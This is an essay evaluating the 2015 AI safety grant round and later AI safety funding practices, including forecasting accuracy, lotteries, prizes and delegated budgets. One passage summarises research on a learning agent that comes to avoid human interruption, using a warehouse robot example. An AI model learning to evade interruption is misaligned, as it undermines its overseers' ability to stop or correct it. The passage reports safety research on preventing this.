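AI Impacts became much better known for a survey that the abstract doesn't mention. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when they expected AI to outperform people. They received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%, and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent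 also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which made it harder to dismiss concern about AI as limited to outsiders.

The dates of the grant and the survey match unusually well. The grant paid for a part-time researcher from September 2015 to September 2016, and the team ran the survey in the middle of 2016. AI Impacts had little other money. Owain Evans, a co-author, also held a 2015 grant, so the round may have supported the survey through two grants.

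Other institutions also took part in AI Impacts' survey, and Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. Someone would have surveyed AI researchers again eventually, though perhaps later or less thoroughly. Longterm Wiki lists a $250,000 grant in June 2022 to repeat the survey, five times what FLI had paid for a year of AI Impacts' work. For its price, FLI's grant looks like the best of the seven.

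### The Oxford-Cambridge policy centre

The University of Oxford announced the round's largest award, $1.5 million, and said it would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The grant's early results included workshops on controlling AI and on responsible development. According to the Future of Life Institute, one workshop had a session on what large funders should support, which Open Philanthropy staff joined.

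FLI also attributed two 2016 papers to the grant, Bostrom's report on openness and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Stuart Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The second paper addresses how an agent can learn to avoid being interrupted. For example, a warehouse robot might earn ten points for fetching boxes from outside and six for sorting boxes indoors. If it starts to rain on half its trips outside, and someone carries the robot back in before it can earn anything, fetching earns only five points on average. The robot then learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it kept going out.

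Armstrong and Orseau showed that some learning methods avoid this. *Q-learning* rates an action by the best the machine could do next, so a person forcing the machine to do something else doesn't distort what it learns. *Sarsa*, a similar method, rates an action by what the machine actually does next, so it needs a small change to avoid the problem.

In 2017, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues in Lausanne extended Orseau and Armstrong's idea to groups of interacting machines, a clear case of use by researchers outside the funded teams. The evidence that the grant led to the original paper is weaker. Orseau and Armstrong probably would have written it without the money, since Orseau had a job at DeepMind, Armstrong had worked on related problems at FHI for years, and they finished the paper within months of the grant's start.

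The centre also had other possible sponsors. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, announced £10 million for a Cambridge-led centre on the future of intelligence, with Oxford as a partner. That was ten times the FLI award, so AI policy research at the two universities would have grown even without FLI's money.

FHI closed in April 2024. By its own account, its faculty at Oxford had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020. The grant was meant to last only until about 2018, and FHI's staff took their knowledge elsewhere, so the closure isn't evidence that the grant failed. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still exists, but to justify the grant, FLI would have to name the people hired with the money and show that they would otherwise have done less useful work. The public record contains too little of this evidence for such a large award.

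### IDSIA and machines that learn like children

Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA received $196,650 for what he called *experience-based AI*. A machine would begin with a small amount of code and improve itself through many small, reversible changes, keeping only those that worked in practice. People would teach it values gradually and test its understanding at each stage, as with a child.

Steunebrink argued for this approach on the grounds that a mathematical proof of a machine's safety depends on a description of its surroundings, and nobody can describe the real world completely. A machine that has learned from experience might cope better with surprises.

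Steunebrink's project promised a "widely applicable" method for controlling how such machines grow. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, lists four papers, but one dates from 2013 and the other three appeared at a single specialist conference. The team had drawn up requirements for teaching a machine ethical values but hadn't published them. Steunebrink said much work remained on the teaching and testing methods, which were the main things the project had promised.

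The approach also required people to spend a lot of time teaching each machine, while most AI researchers were making progress by training neural networks on large amounts of data. Developers today rely more on testing than on proof, but there is no sign that they got this from IDSIA. The bet doesn't look good, but it wasn't absurd in 2015, when few people knew which kind of AI would succeed. A funder willing to support unpopular ideas should expect several results like this.

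### How the seven bets compare

| Grant | Amount | Main output | Later standing | Link from grant to output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | $342,727 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Leads a Berkeley centre | Weak for the paper, uncertain for the centre | Good research, but perhaps little added |
| Liang | $255,160 | Influence functions, work on failure detection | Later grants of $2.8 million; method in wide use | Moderate | Good |
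| Christiano | $50,000 | No paper listed in 2016 | Helped develop learning from human feedback | Weak | Can't yet be judged |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | Survey of AI researchers | Repeated with new funding | Fairly strong | Very good |
| MIRI | $250,000 | Logical induction, quantilizers | Admired mathematics with little practical use | Weak to moderate | Can't yet be judged |
| Oxford-Cambridge centre | $1,500,000 | Workshops, two early papers | FHI closed in 2024 | Weak for the best-known paper | Disappointing for its size |
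| IDSIA | $196,650 | Three papers from 2016 | Method unfinished in 2016 | Strong for a small output | Poor |

The recipients' later success is a poor guide to what the grants added. Christiano and Russell had the most influence, but they were already committed to the subject and could attract other support. AI Impacts had few other sources of funding, so a small grant probably made more difference there.

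### Workshops and careers

The round's clearest effect on the research community may have been *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a one-day workshop at a major machine learning conference in June 2016. Its organisers came from Stanford, Oregon State, MIRI and Cambridge. They discussed attacks on classifiers, learning systems that take too many risks, and ways to guarantee that a machine obeys certain rules. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field. Kumar reports that Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions.

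Liang was one of the organisers, so it would be better to know what the audience did next. An evaluator could take the list of speakers, check who had worked on safety before June 2016, and see who still did three years later. Interest in attacks on neural networks was already growing, so a similar workshop might have taken place without the grants. But it might not have brought university machine learning specialists together with MIRI's mathematicians, which was unusual at the time.

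MIRI's own workshops offer a ready-made sample. The Future of Life Institute published the names of participants in six held between April and August 2016, including 37 people from outside MIRI. Some of them later did important safety work:

- Nisan Stiennon, then at Google, became the first author of a 2020 paper on training a model to write summaries from human feedback.
- Jan Leike, then at FHI, worked with Christiano on summarising books in the same way.
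- Daniel Filan, then at the Australian National University, went to four of the workshops and was interviewing safety researchers for a podcast by 2021.

The workshops may not have caused this, because people who spend a weekend discussing how to specify a machine's preferences are already interested in safety. Leike had also co-written a paper with MIRI's staff that appeared that year. The workshops may still have introduced participants to collaborators or helped them decide on a career. To find out, an evaluator should contact all 37 participants, including those who never worked on safety again, and ask what they had planned to do before they came.

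A wider survey could ask today's safety researchers what drew them into the field. It should start with an open question before listing possible influences, because more people will remember FLI if the questionnaire mentions it first. Most people will name a book, a friend or a teacher, and few students know who paid for their teacher's course. Suppose 300 researchers reply and only three mention a 2015 grant, but 30 say that a course or supervisor was decisive. The evaluator then has to find out who funded those courses and supervisors, and whether the teaching would have happened without that funding.

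Such surveys also miss everyone who has left the field, and people remember their own past as more orderly than it was. Documents written at the time, such as an application essay or a thesis proposal, help check those memories. For the people test, it is best to estimate when each person would have entered the field without the grant. If they would have entered two years later, the grant added two researcher-years, however distinguished they are now.

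### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

Stuart Russell's contact with the National Science Foundation is the best-documented way the round could have affected a public agency. According to Open Philanthropy, the agency issued a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, and Russell argued for including similar wording in FLI's call for proposals.

This is good evidence that FLI's ideas reached the agency, but not that the agency adopted them. Hector Munoz-Avila, the programme director who contacted Russell, did so partly because of the open letter, and FLI would have published its call even if it had then funded different projects. Russell didn't need a grant to offer advice. The grants may have strengthened his case by showing that serious researchers wanted to do such work, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

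Even if the agency used Russell's wording, that would advance research only if it changed what the agency funded or what applicants proposed, which has also not been shown. An evaluator could compare the projects funded under the call with the same researchers' earlier work. Open Philanthropy concluded only that respected academics might have more influence on government funders than it had expected. This suggests that persuading one official could be worth more than several research grants.

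The case that the round influenced DARPA, the US military research agency, is much weaker. DARPA started its explainable AI programme in 2016, and the timing is the only evidence of a link. Military officers have their own reasons to want explanations from machines they rely on, and researchers had already worked on the problem for decades. Planning documents or an interview with the programme's manager could change this, but for now the round deserves no credit for the programme.

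### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

The grants could also have done harm. The most serious case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was more than four times the size of the whole 2015 round. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the extra money. The partnership would include a board seat for Holden Karnofsky and regular talks about safety. It seemed valuable to have someone involved who worried about the consequences if OpenAI was going to be among the first to build very powerful AI.

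Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have helped him understand OpenAI, but also made it harder for him to judge the grant impartially.

Critics argue that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped to start a race to build more capable AI, leaving less time to solve the safety problems Open Philanthropy cared about. OpenAI used its money to make AI more capable, and the support of a funder known for its concern about safety may have reassured researchers who would otherwise have stayed away. OpenAI's success then pushed its competitors to move faster, especially after it released ChatGPT in 2022.

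Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI had rich backers before 2017 and found much richer ones afterwards, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. They argue that the technology would have advanced without OpenAI, because Google's researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. They add that OpenAI employed some of the world's best safety researchers, and that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy a say in decisions that would otherwise have been left to people less worried about the risks.

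The money may have mattered more than this defence implies. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave about 23% of that, before Microsoft invested. Without the grant, other donors might have given the money, or OpenAI might have looked for investors sooner.

It is just as hard to tell what the board seat achieved. OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board. He may have won safeguards in return or prevented something worse, but outsiders can't see the board's discussions. He left in 2021. When a later board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors forced it to take him back within days. This suggests that a single seat would have given Karnofsky little control in a crisis, though he could still have influenced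 less contentious decisions.

The verdict depends on two counterfactuals.

| | OpenAI would have raised the money anyway | OpenAI would have grown more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The board seat made OpenAI more careful | The grant probably did good | The extra care has to be weighed against the lost time |
| The board seat changed little | The grant mostly saved other donors money | The grant probably did harm |

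An evaluator who is confident about only one of the two questions usually still can't reach a verdict. OpenAI's fundraising plans from early 2017 would help answer the first, and board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would help answer the second. Without them, the fair verdict is "unknown". That is uncomfortable for a $30 million grant, but OpenAI's later importance is not enough reason to list the grant among the early funders' successes.

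### Human feedback as a safety method and a product

Research on learning from human feedback raises the same question. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down exactly, but the method also made language models much more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size without such training. The trained models also made up facts less often and produced somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT.

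Without human feedback, companies might have released chatbots that were less helpful and more offensive, or they might have waited longer to release any. In the second case, the method sped up the race. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that the effect on overall progress was probably small, because companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and would soon have found a similar technique. He also thought that withholding the method would have left people underestimating what the companies' models could do, until someone released those abilities all at once.

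This defence is reasonable, but it reduces the credit as well as the blame. If companies would soon have found the method anyway, the early research gained only a little time for safety too. The strongest remaining benefit is that people who cared about safety developed the method first, studied its weaknesses and trained others to use it. Christiano's own test is that alignment research should advance alignment more than AI in general, and it is still disputed whether this research passed. His $50,000 grant from the 2015 round had so little to do with the research that FLI deserves hardly any of the credit or the blame.

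## Choosing the next grants under deep uncertainty

It is fairly easy to say now which of the early grants look good, but a funder choosing new ones has to decide before anyone knows which research will matter. The funder usually faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. One expert may think a mathematical theory of ideal agents is the only work that will help in the end, while another thinks it worthless, and no data can settle the argument before the funder has to choose.

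### What heavy-tailed returns imply

Suppose the values of grants follow a *lognormal distribution*, which means their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, determines how unequal the grants are. If σ is 2, a grant one standard deviation above the median is worth 7.4 (e²) times as much as the median grant, and a grant two standard deviations above is worth 55 times as much.

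The mean of such a distribution is e^(σ²/2) times the median, which is also 7.4 when σ is 2. Only about 16% of grants are worth more than the mean. The best 5%, or about two grants in a round of 37, account for about 64% of the value, and the worse half account for 2%.

| σ | Mean ÷ median | Grants that beat the mean | Value held by the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 31% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 64% |
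| 3 | 90 | 7% | 91% |

Nobody has measured σ for AI safety grants, so 2 is only an illustration. The curve also cannot represent grants that do harm, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have done.

Even so, it shows why a success rate is a poor way to judge a funder. Suppose two funders make only $100,000 grants. Funder A's median grant produces research worth $25,000, with a σ of 2. Funder B's median grant produces $50,000, with a σ of 1. For both, 24% of grants are worth more than they cost. But A's strategy is excellent, because its average grant is worth $185,000, while B's is wasteful, because its average grant is worth only $82,000. B can't excuse its failures by saying that research is risky, because its successes are too small to make up for them.

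Luck makes the two even harder to tell apart. The best 1% of A's grants would account for 37% of the value, but a round of 37 grants has a 69% chance of including none of them.

### How well grantmakers predict results

Grantmakers would need no other policy if they could identify the best 5% of grants in advance. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording numerical predictions about grants in early 2016, too late for the 2015 round. A typical prediction gives a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date.

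Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. Their probabilities were mostly about right, except at the extremes. Events staff thought almost impossible, with an average chance of 6%, happened 12% of the time. Events they thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these.

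The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, which is only somewhat better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%.

Prieto attributed this to low *resolution*, meaning the forecasts didn't distinguish well between events that happened and events that didn't. The staff's resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would match that by sorting predictions into two equal groups, if 69% came true in one group and 31% in the other. Staff spent seconds or minutes on most forecasts, so more effort might improve them.

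The true record could be worse, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. The predictions were also fairly easy. Prieto's examples include hiring, renewals and commitments by companies, and only 13% of the predictions were about outcomes four or more years away. Predicting such things is very different from predicting whether anyone will need a grantee's work in ten years.

The record of another funder, GiveWell, looks similar. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. The researchers were slightly too confident, both when they expected something to happen and when they expected it not to. They and their grantees also often underestimated how long things would take.

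Even weak foresight is very valuable when returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose a funder supports one applicant in eight, as FLI did in 2015, and σ is 2. The benefit of choosing by score then depends on the correlation between an applicant's score and the logarithm of the project's value.

| Correlation | Average value of the chosen projects, compared with picking at random |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times |
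| 0.2 | 1.8 times |
| 0.4 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 6.4 times |

The resolution Prieto found corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.4. The correlation is probably lower for predictions of research value, but even 0.2 would almost double what a round achieves. Reviewing proposals is therefore worthwhile, even though reviewers will miss most of the best ones.

### Big bets or a wide spread

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defended *hits-based giving*. He was willing to support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. His examples include Katharine McCormick, who, by one historian's account, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists are well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide public.

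Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, because strong evidence usually means that others have already funded the idea. He thought very few people should make the decisions, since a large committee tends to choose defensible projects over extraordinary ones. He also thought the funder shouldn't rule out grants to friends of the staff, but should disclose the ties and look for opposing views.

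But a careless funder could say all the same things. Karnofsky accepted that his approach carried a real risk of overconfidence. He also acknowledged that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, though he thought the list of comparable philanthropists was short. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to check the approach by counting hits. By the usual statistical standards, telling a hit rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 185 grants, and people would first have to agree on what counts as a hit.

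Spreading money over many agendas makes more sense when experts disagree about which ones will succeed. Suppose three agendas compete for $9 million, exactly one will matter, and nobody can tell which. If each needs $3 million to produce results, splitting the money guarantees success, while putting it all into one agenda succeeds a third of the time. But if each needs $9 million, splitting the money leaves all three with too little to succeed. So the choice depends largely on the minimum an agenda needs to produce results.

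Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March 2026 that it was spreading its bets on AI because it had no single theory of how to make AI go well. Governments have also spread their bets. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up the Alignment Project, an international fund that has £27 million and made 60 awards in its first round.

Research agendas can look more varied than they are. Ten projects that each study a different way of monitoring an AI system's written reasoning would all lose value if systems stopped writing their reasoning down. A funder should spread its money across projects that rely on different assumptions as well as projects on different topics.

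### Small first grants and trust in people

A funder can also start small and give more to the projects that go well. Say that two of 20 projects are good, that a good project turns each dollar into $10 of value, and that the other 18 produce nothing. A funder with $6 million could give each project $300,000, which would produce $6 million of value. Or it could give each one $100,000 and, a year later, divide the remaining $4 million between the two that look best. If it identifies both good projects, the total rises to $42 million. If the first year's results don't help it identify them, its second choice is a guess and the expected total is $6 million again, so the benefit of starting small depends on how much the funder learns from the first grants.

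Berger's favourite example is the programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research. It was a student side project when it received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife works there. He didn't say how many similar first grants led nowhere, so the example shows that the policy can work but not how often it does.

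A first grant can also make later ones easier to get for the wrong reasons, as the Dutch study of near-winners found. Manifund's early funding for the founders of Timaeus is a possible case. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* explains that four people with budgets from Manifund shared the cost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave Timaeus $500,000. Jesse Hoogland, who led the team, was fairly sure that the early public support had helped to persuade later funders. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought the later money would probably have come anyway and that the early funding mainly let the team start several months sooner. If later funders did rely on who the first funders were, they learned less from the early grant than they could have.

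Funders also have to decide whether to choose projects or people. Karnofsky preferred to back strong leaders with few conditions, since they know more than the funder. The 2015 round gives this approach some support. Two of its most useful results, Percy Liang's work on influence functions and AI Impacts' survey, don't appear in the summaries of the winning proposals, so strict conditions might have prevented both.

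A funder that chooses people rather than projects will tend to pick those it already knows, or those with a long record, who can most easily find money elsewhere. It should give the freedom to change plans to researchers who have little other support, and ask them each year what they've learned rather than whether they followed the plan.

### Lotteries, delegated budgets and prizes

Choosing every winner by lot would ignore whatever the reviewers know. A partial lottery among proposals near the funding line would lose much less expected value. In a round with 300 applicants and 37 grants, the funder could draw lots for the last ten grants among the 20 proposals closest to the line. With a σ of 2 and a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4, this would reduce the expected value of those ten grants by only 3% to 6%.

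In return, the funder gets a fair comparison group. One round would be too small to learn much from, but a large funder could draw 30 winners from 60 borderline proposals each year. After three years it would have 90 funded and 90 unfunded applicants, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the Dutch study.

A lottery would have plenty of good proposals to draw from. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project of Manifund, finished giving out $1 million. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects. A funder would have to tell applicants about the lottery beforehand, and some of them would dislike it. The funder should also keep potentially harmful projects out of the draw.

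Delegating budgets to individual grantmakers lets them use private knowledge that a central committee lacks. For example, Evan Hubinger, one of the four people who funded Timaeus's founders, had previously mentored one of them, Hoogland. Individual grantmakers can also decide quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now gives around 40 people $400,000 to $500,000 each to make fast grants, about $20 million in all.

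When many people can each make grants alone, a project needs only one of them to approve it. If each of 40 people has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is 87%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The same effect helps good ideas that most people overlook. Delegating grant decisions therefore suits small projects that can do little damage. A funder could also let any two budget-holders delay a grant they think is dangerous.

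Prizes for finished work avoid much of the need to predict. In 2026 Max Harms started a fund for research on *corrigibility*, the tendency of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises at least $200,000, about half for grants and half for prizes. By November the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes. According to a comment on the announcement, Harms had also set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which should encourage researchers to report problems with the idea.

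If someone finished their work before hearing of a prize, the prize can only help by persuading people to do similar work in the hope of another, so they have to believe the funder will pay again. Researchers also need an income in the meantime. A 10% chance of $50,000 is worth $5,000 on average, which won't support a year of research.

Prizes work better when the recipients already have plenty of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another's security. The companies can easily pay for the inspections up front, so a prize may be enough to change their plans.

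### What the design of the 2015 round gained and lost

FLI gave itself more chances to find an exceptional project by making 37 grants instead of a few large ones. If one project in a hundred is exceptional, a round of 37 has a 31% chance of including at least one, compared with 7% for seven grants of about $1 million each. Small grants also suited people with little other support. FLI would probably never have funded AI Impacts if it had required every project to cost $1 million.

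The range of subjects was a sensible hedge, since in 2015 nobody knew whether technical research, law or economics would matter most. But many of the grants were too small to be useful, since they couldn't pay for even one full-time student. Twenty grants of $335,000 would have cost the same, and many of those teams could have hired someone. There would still have been an 18% chance that the twenty included a one-in-a-hundred project.

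The money was also less spread out than you would expect from the number of grants, because much of it went to the Oxford-Cambridge policy centre and little to neural networks. By 2015 deep learning already led in image and speech recognition, so a funder who thought it had even a 10% chance of producing powerful AI had good reason to reserve more for it. A tenth of the listed total would have paid for five grants of the median size. FLI would probably have had to seek out such projects rather than wait for them.

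FLI had no plan to give its best projects much larger sums afterwards, but Open Philanthropy later gave over $12 million to Liang's group, Stuart Russell's centre and MIRI, about 14 times what FLI had awarded Liang, Russell and MIRI. The round thus served partly as a trial for a much richer funder. It would have been a better trial if FLI had collected results that let Open Philanthropy compare the projects, though Open Philanthropy already knew and admired some of these researchers.

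### How funders chose in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, today's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A single grant of $160 million, 24 times the listed total of the 2015 round, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

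Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation about the idea, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It says it moves faster because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because staff time limits how much it can do.

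If a year's delay would make the research useless, it is better to decide quickly, even with more mistakes. But quick decisions are harder to evaluate later, because with two people involved there are few independent opinions to compare with the result. Large grants also give a funder fewer chances to learn. Coefficient Giving partly makes up for this by making many smaller awards, including more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. It still uses forecasts internally, so it could check whether its fast decisions turn out worse than its slow ones.

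The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, relies on panels. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each panellist estimates the value of the next dollar for every project at each level of funding. Suppose someone has $300,000 to recommend. The first $100,000 for project A is worth ten points and the second is worth four, while for project B the first is worth six and the second five. The best division is $100,000 for A and $200,000 for B. Tallinn rates the panellists in a similar way, and software calculates the grants.

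In 2025 there were 12 panellists, in one main group and two smaller ones concerned with fairness and freedom. Their recommendations differed enormously.

| Recipient | Main group | Freedom group | Fairness group | Average of all panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
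| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |

The last column comes from a simulated panellist who used everyone's average estimates. These amounts aren't independent votes, because money from one group can make another group's money unnecessary, and the groups had different aims. Still, three panellists accounted for 97% of the money recommended for MIRI. This is how hits-based giving should work, since a committee that needed a majority might have given MIRI very little. It also means the choice of panellists matters as much as the quality of the projects.

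The 2026 round showed how unpredictable the system can be. Manifund reports that the fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million and ended up with $63 million, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The freedom group's share was $31 million, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some panellists, and some recommended applications had not gone ahead. The company has since set up a panel of outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

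Oliver Habryka started a similar system in July 2026. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a platform on which funders can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second pays anything above that. Habryka suggests that funders spend about ten hours choosing evaluators, or 50 if they want to judge the projects directly. According to the site, the first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, but no results had been published there by 1 November.

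Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money that follows their advice, which pays them to be persuasive whether or not they are right. Invited grantors have better incentives. They can fund a project at once and recover the money if the next round supports it, and Habryka encourages funders to give bigger budgets to grantors whose projects do well. Like a prize, this rewards grantors for results, but it depends on someone checking years later which projects did well.

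Institutions may not last long enough for that. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, closed in August 2026. Its managers had decided to step back, and *Closing the LTFF* says that donors had trusted those particular people. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* replaces it, with most grants between $10,000 and $150,000 and a stated tolerance for failure. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its assessment of the old fund can't be used to judge the new one because the team and scope have changed, which leaves donors without a track record to rely on.

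BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes many small grants. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. They totalled $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. Decisions in its fastest programme take five days on average.

At the other extreme, Harms ran the whole first round of the corrigibility fund alone. He read over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total, and had enough money to fund only eight, at a cost of $132,000. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, he thought many others deserved funding and advised many of them to apply through Lightcone Commons. It was his first time making grants, and he published his methods in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. An evaluator could follow up these applicants fairly easily, because one person made every decision and money was clearly short.

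### What to record when making a grant

FLI and Open Philanthropy could easily have kept and shared evidence that evaluators of the 2015 round lack. A funder making grants today should record five things.

| Record | What to write down | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Probabilities and deadlines for specific results, with and without the grant | Whether the funder can tell good projects from bad ones |
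| Scores | Each reviewer's score before any discussion, and where the funding line fell | Whether reviewers agreed, and which grants were marginal |
| Rejected finalists | Names, project summaries and permission to contact them | What similar teams did without the money |
| Other funding | Current and pending grants, and what the team would do if turned down | How much of the work would have happened anyway |
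| Review date | A date, a named reviewer and money to pay for the review | Results that appear after the grant ends |

Predictions should cover the rejected finalists too. For each finalist, reviewers could estimate the chance that outside researchers will be using one of the team's results within five years, both with the grant and without it. Suppose the average estimates are 30% with a grant and 10% without. The funder can check the first figure against the funded teams and the second against the rejected ones. If outside researchers are using results from ten of 38 rejected teams (26%), the grants probably added much less than the reviewers believed.

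Someone other than the grantmaker should score the predictions, on a fixed date. At Open Philanthropy, 487 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due by March 2022 had not been scored, mostly because staff leave scoring until they consider renewing a grant. A fixed date also helps to avoid a bias towards projects that are still going. For research, it is reasonable to hold a first review two years after the grant ends and a second ten years after the award.

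The records should remain available even if the fund closes. The fund could leave a sealed copy with a university library or another funder, to be opened on the review date. Applicants should agree to this on the application form.

None of this is expensive. Sempere's valuation of nine AI safety grants took 2.6 to 4.9 person-hours per grant. At that rate, reviewing all 37 grants from 2015 would take 96 to 181 hours. Recording the 75 or so finalists, at half an hour each, would bring the total to between 134 and 219 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $13,000 to $22,000, or at most a third of one per cent of the money awarded.

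Staff time is scarcer than money at the largest funders. Manifund counts 232 grants in 2025 from the two Coefficient Giving funds that cover AI. Reviewing them all would take 600 to 1,140 hours, or a third to two thirds of one person's working year. Outside reviewers could do most of this work if the grantmakers had written down their predictions.

A full review would cost 4% to 7% of an average BlueDot grant, which is too much for grants that small. BlueDot could instead record a single prediction for every grant and review one in 20, chosen at random. That would mean 64 reviews and 166 to 313 hours of work. A random sample would also include failures that nobody remembers.
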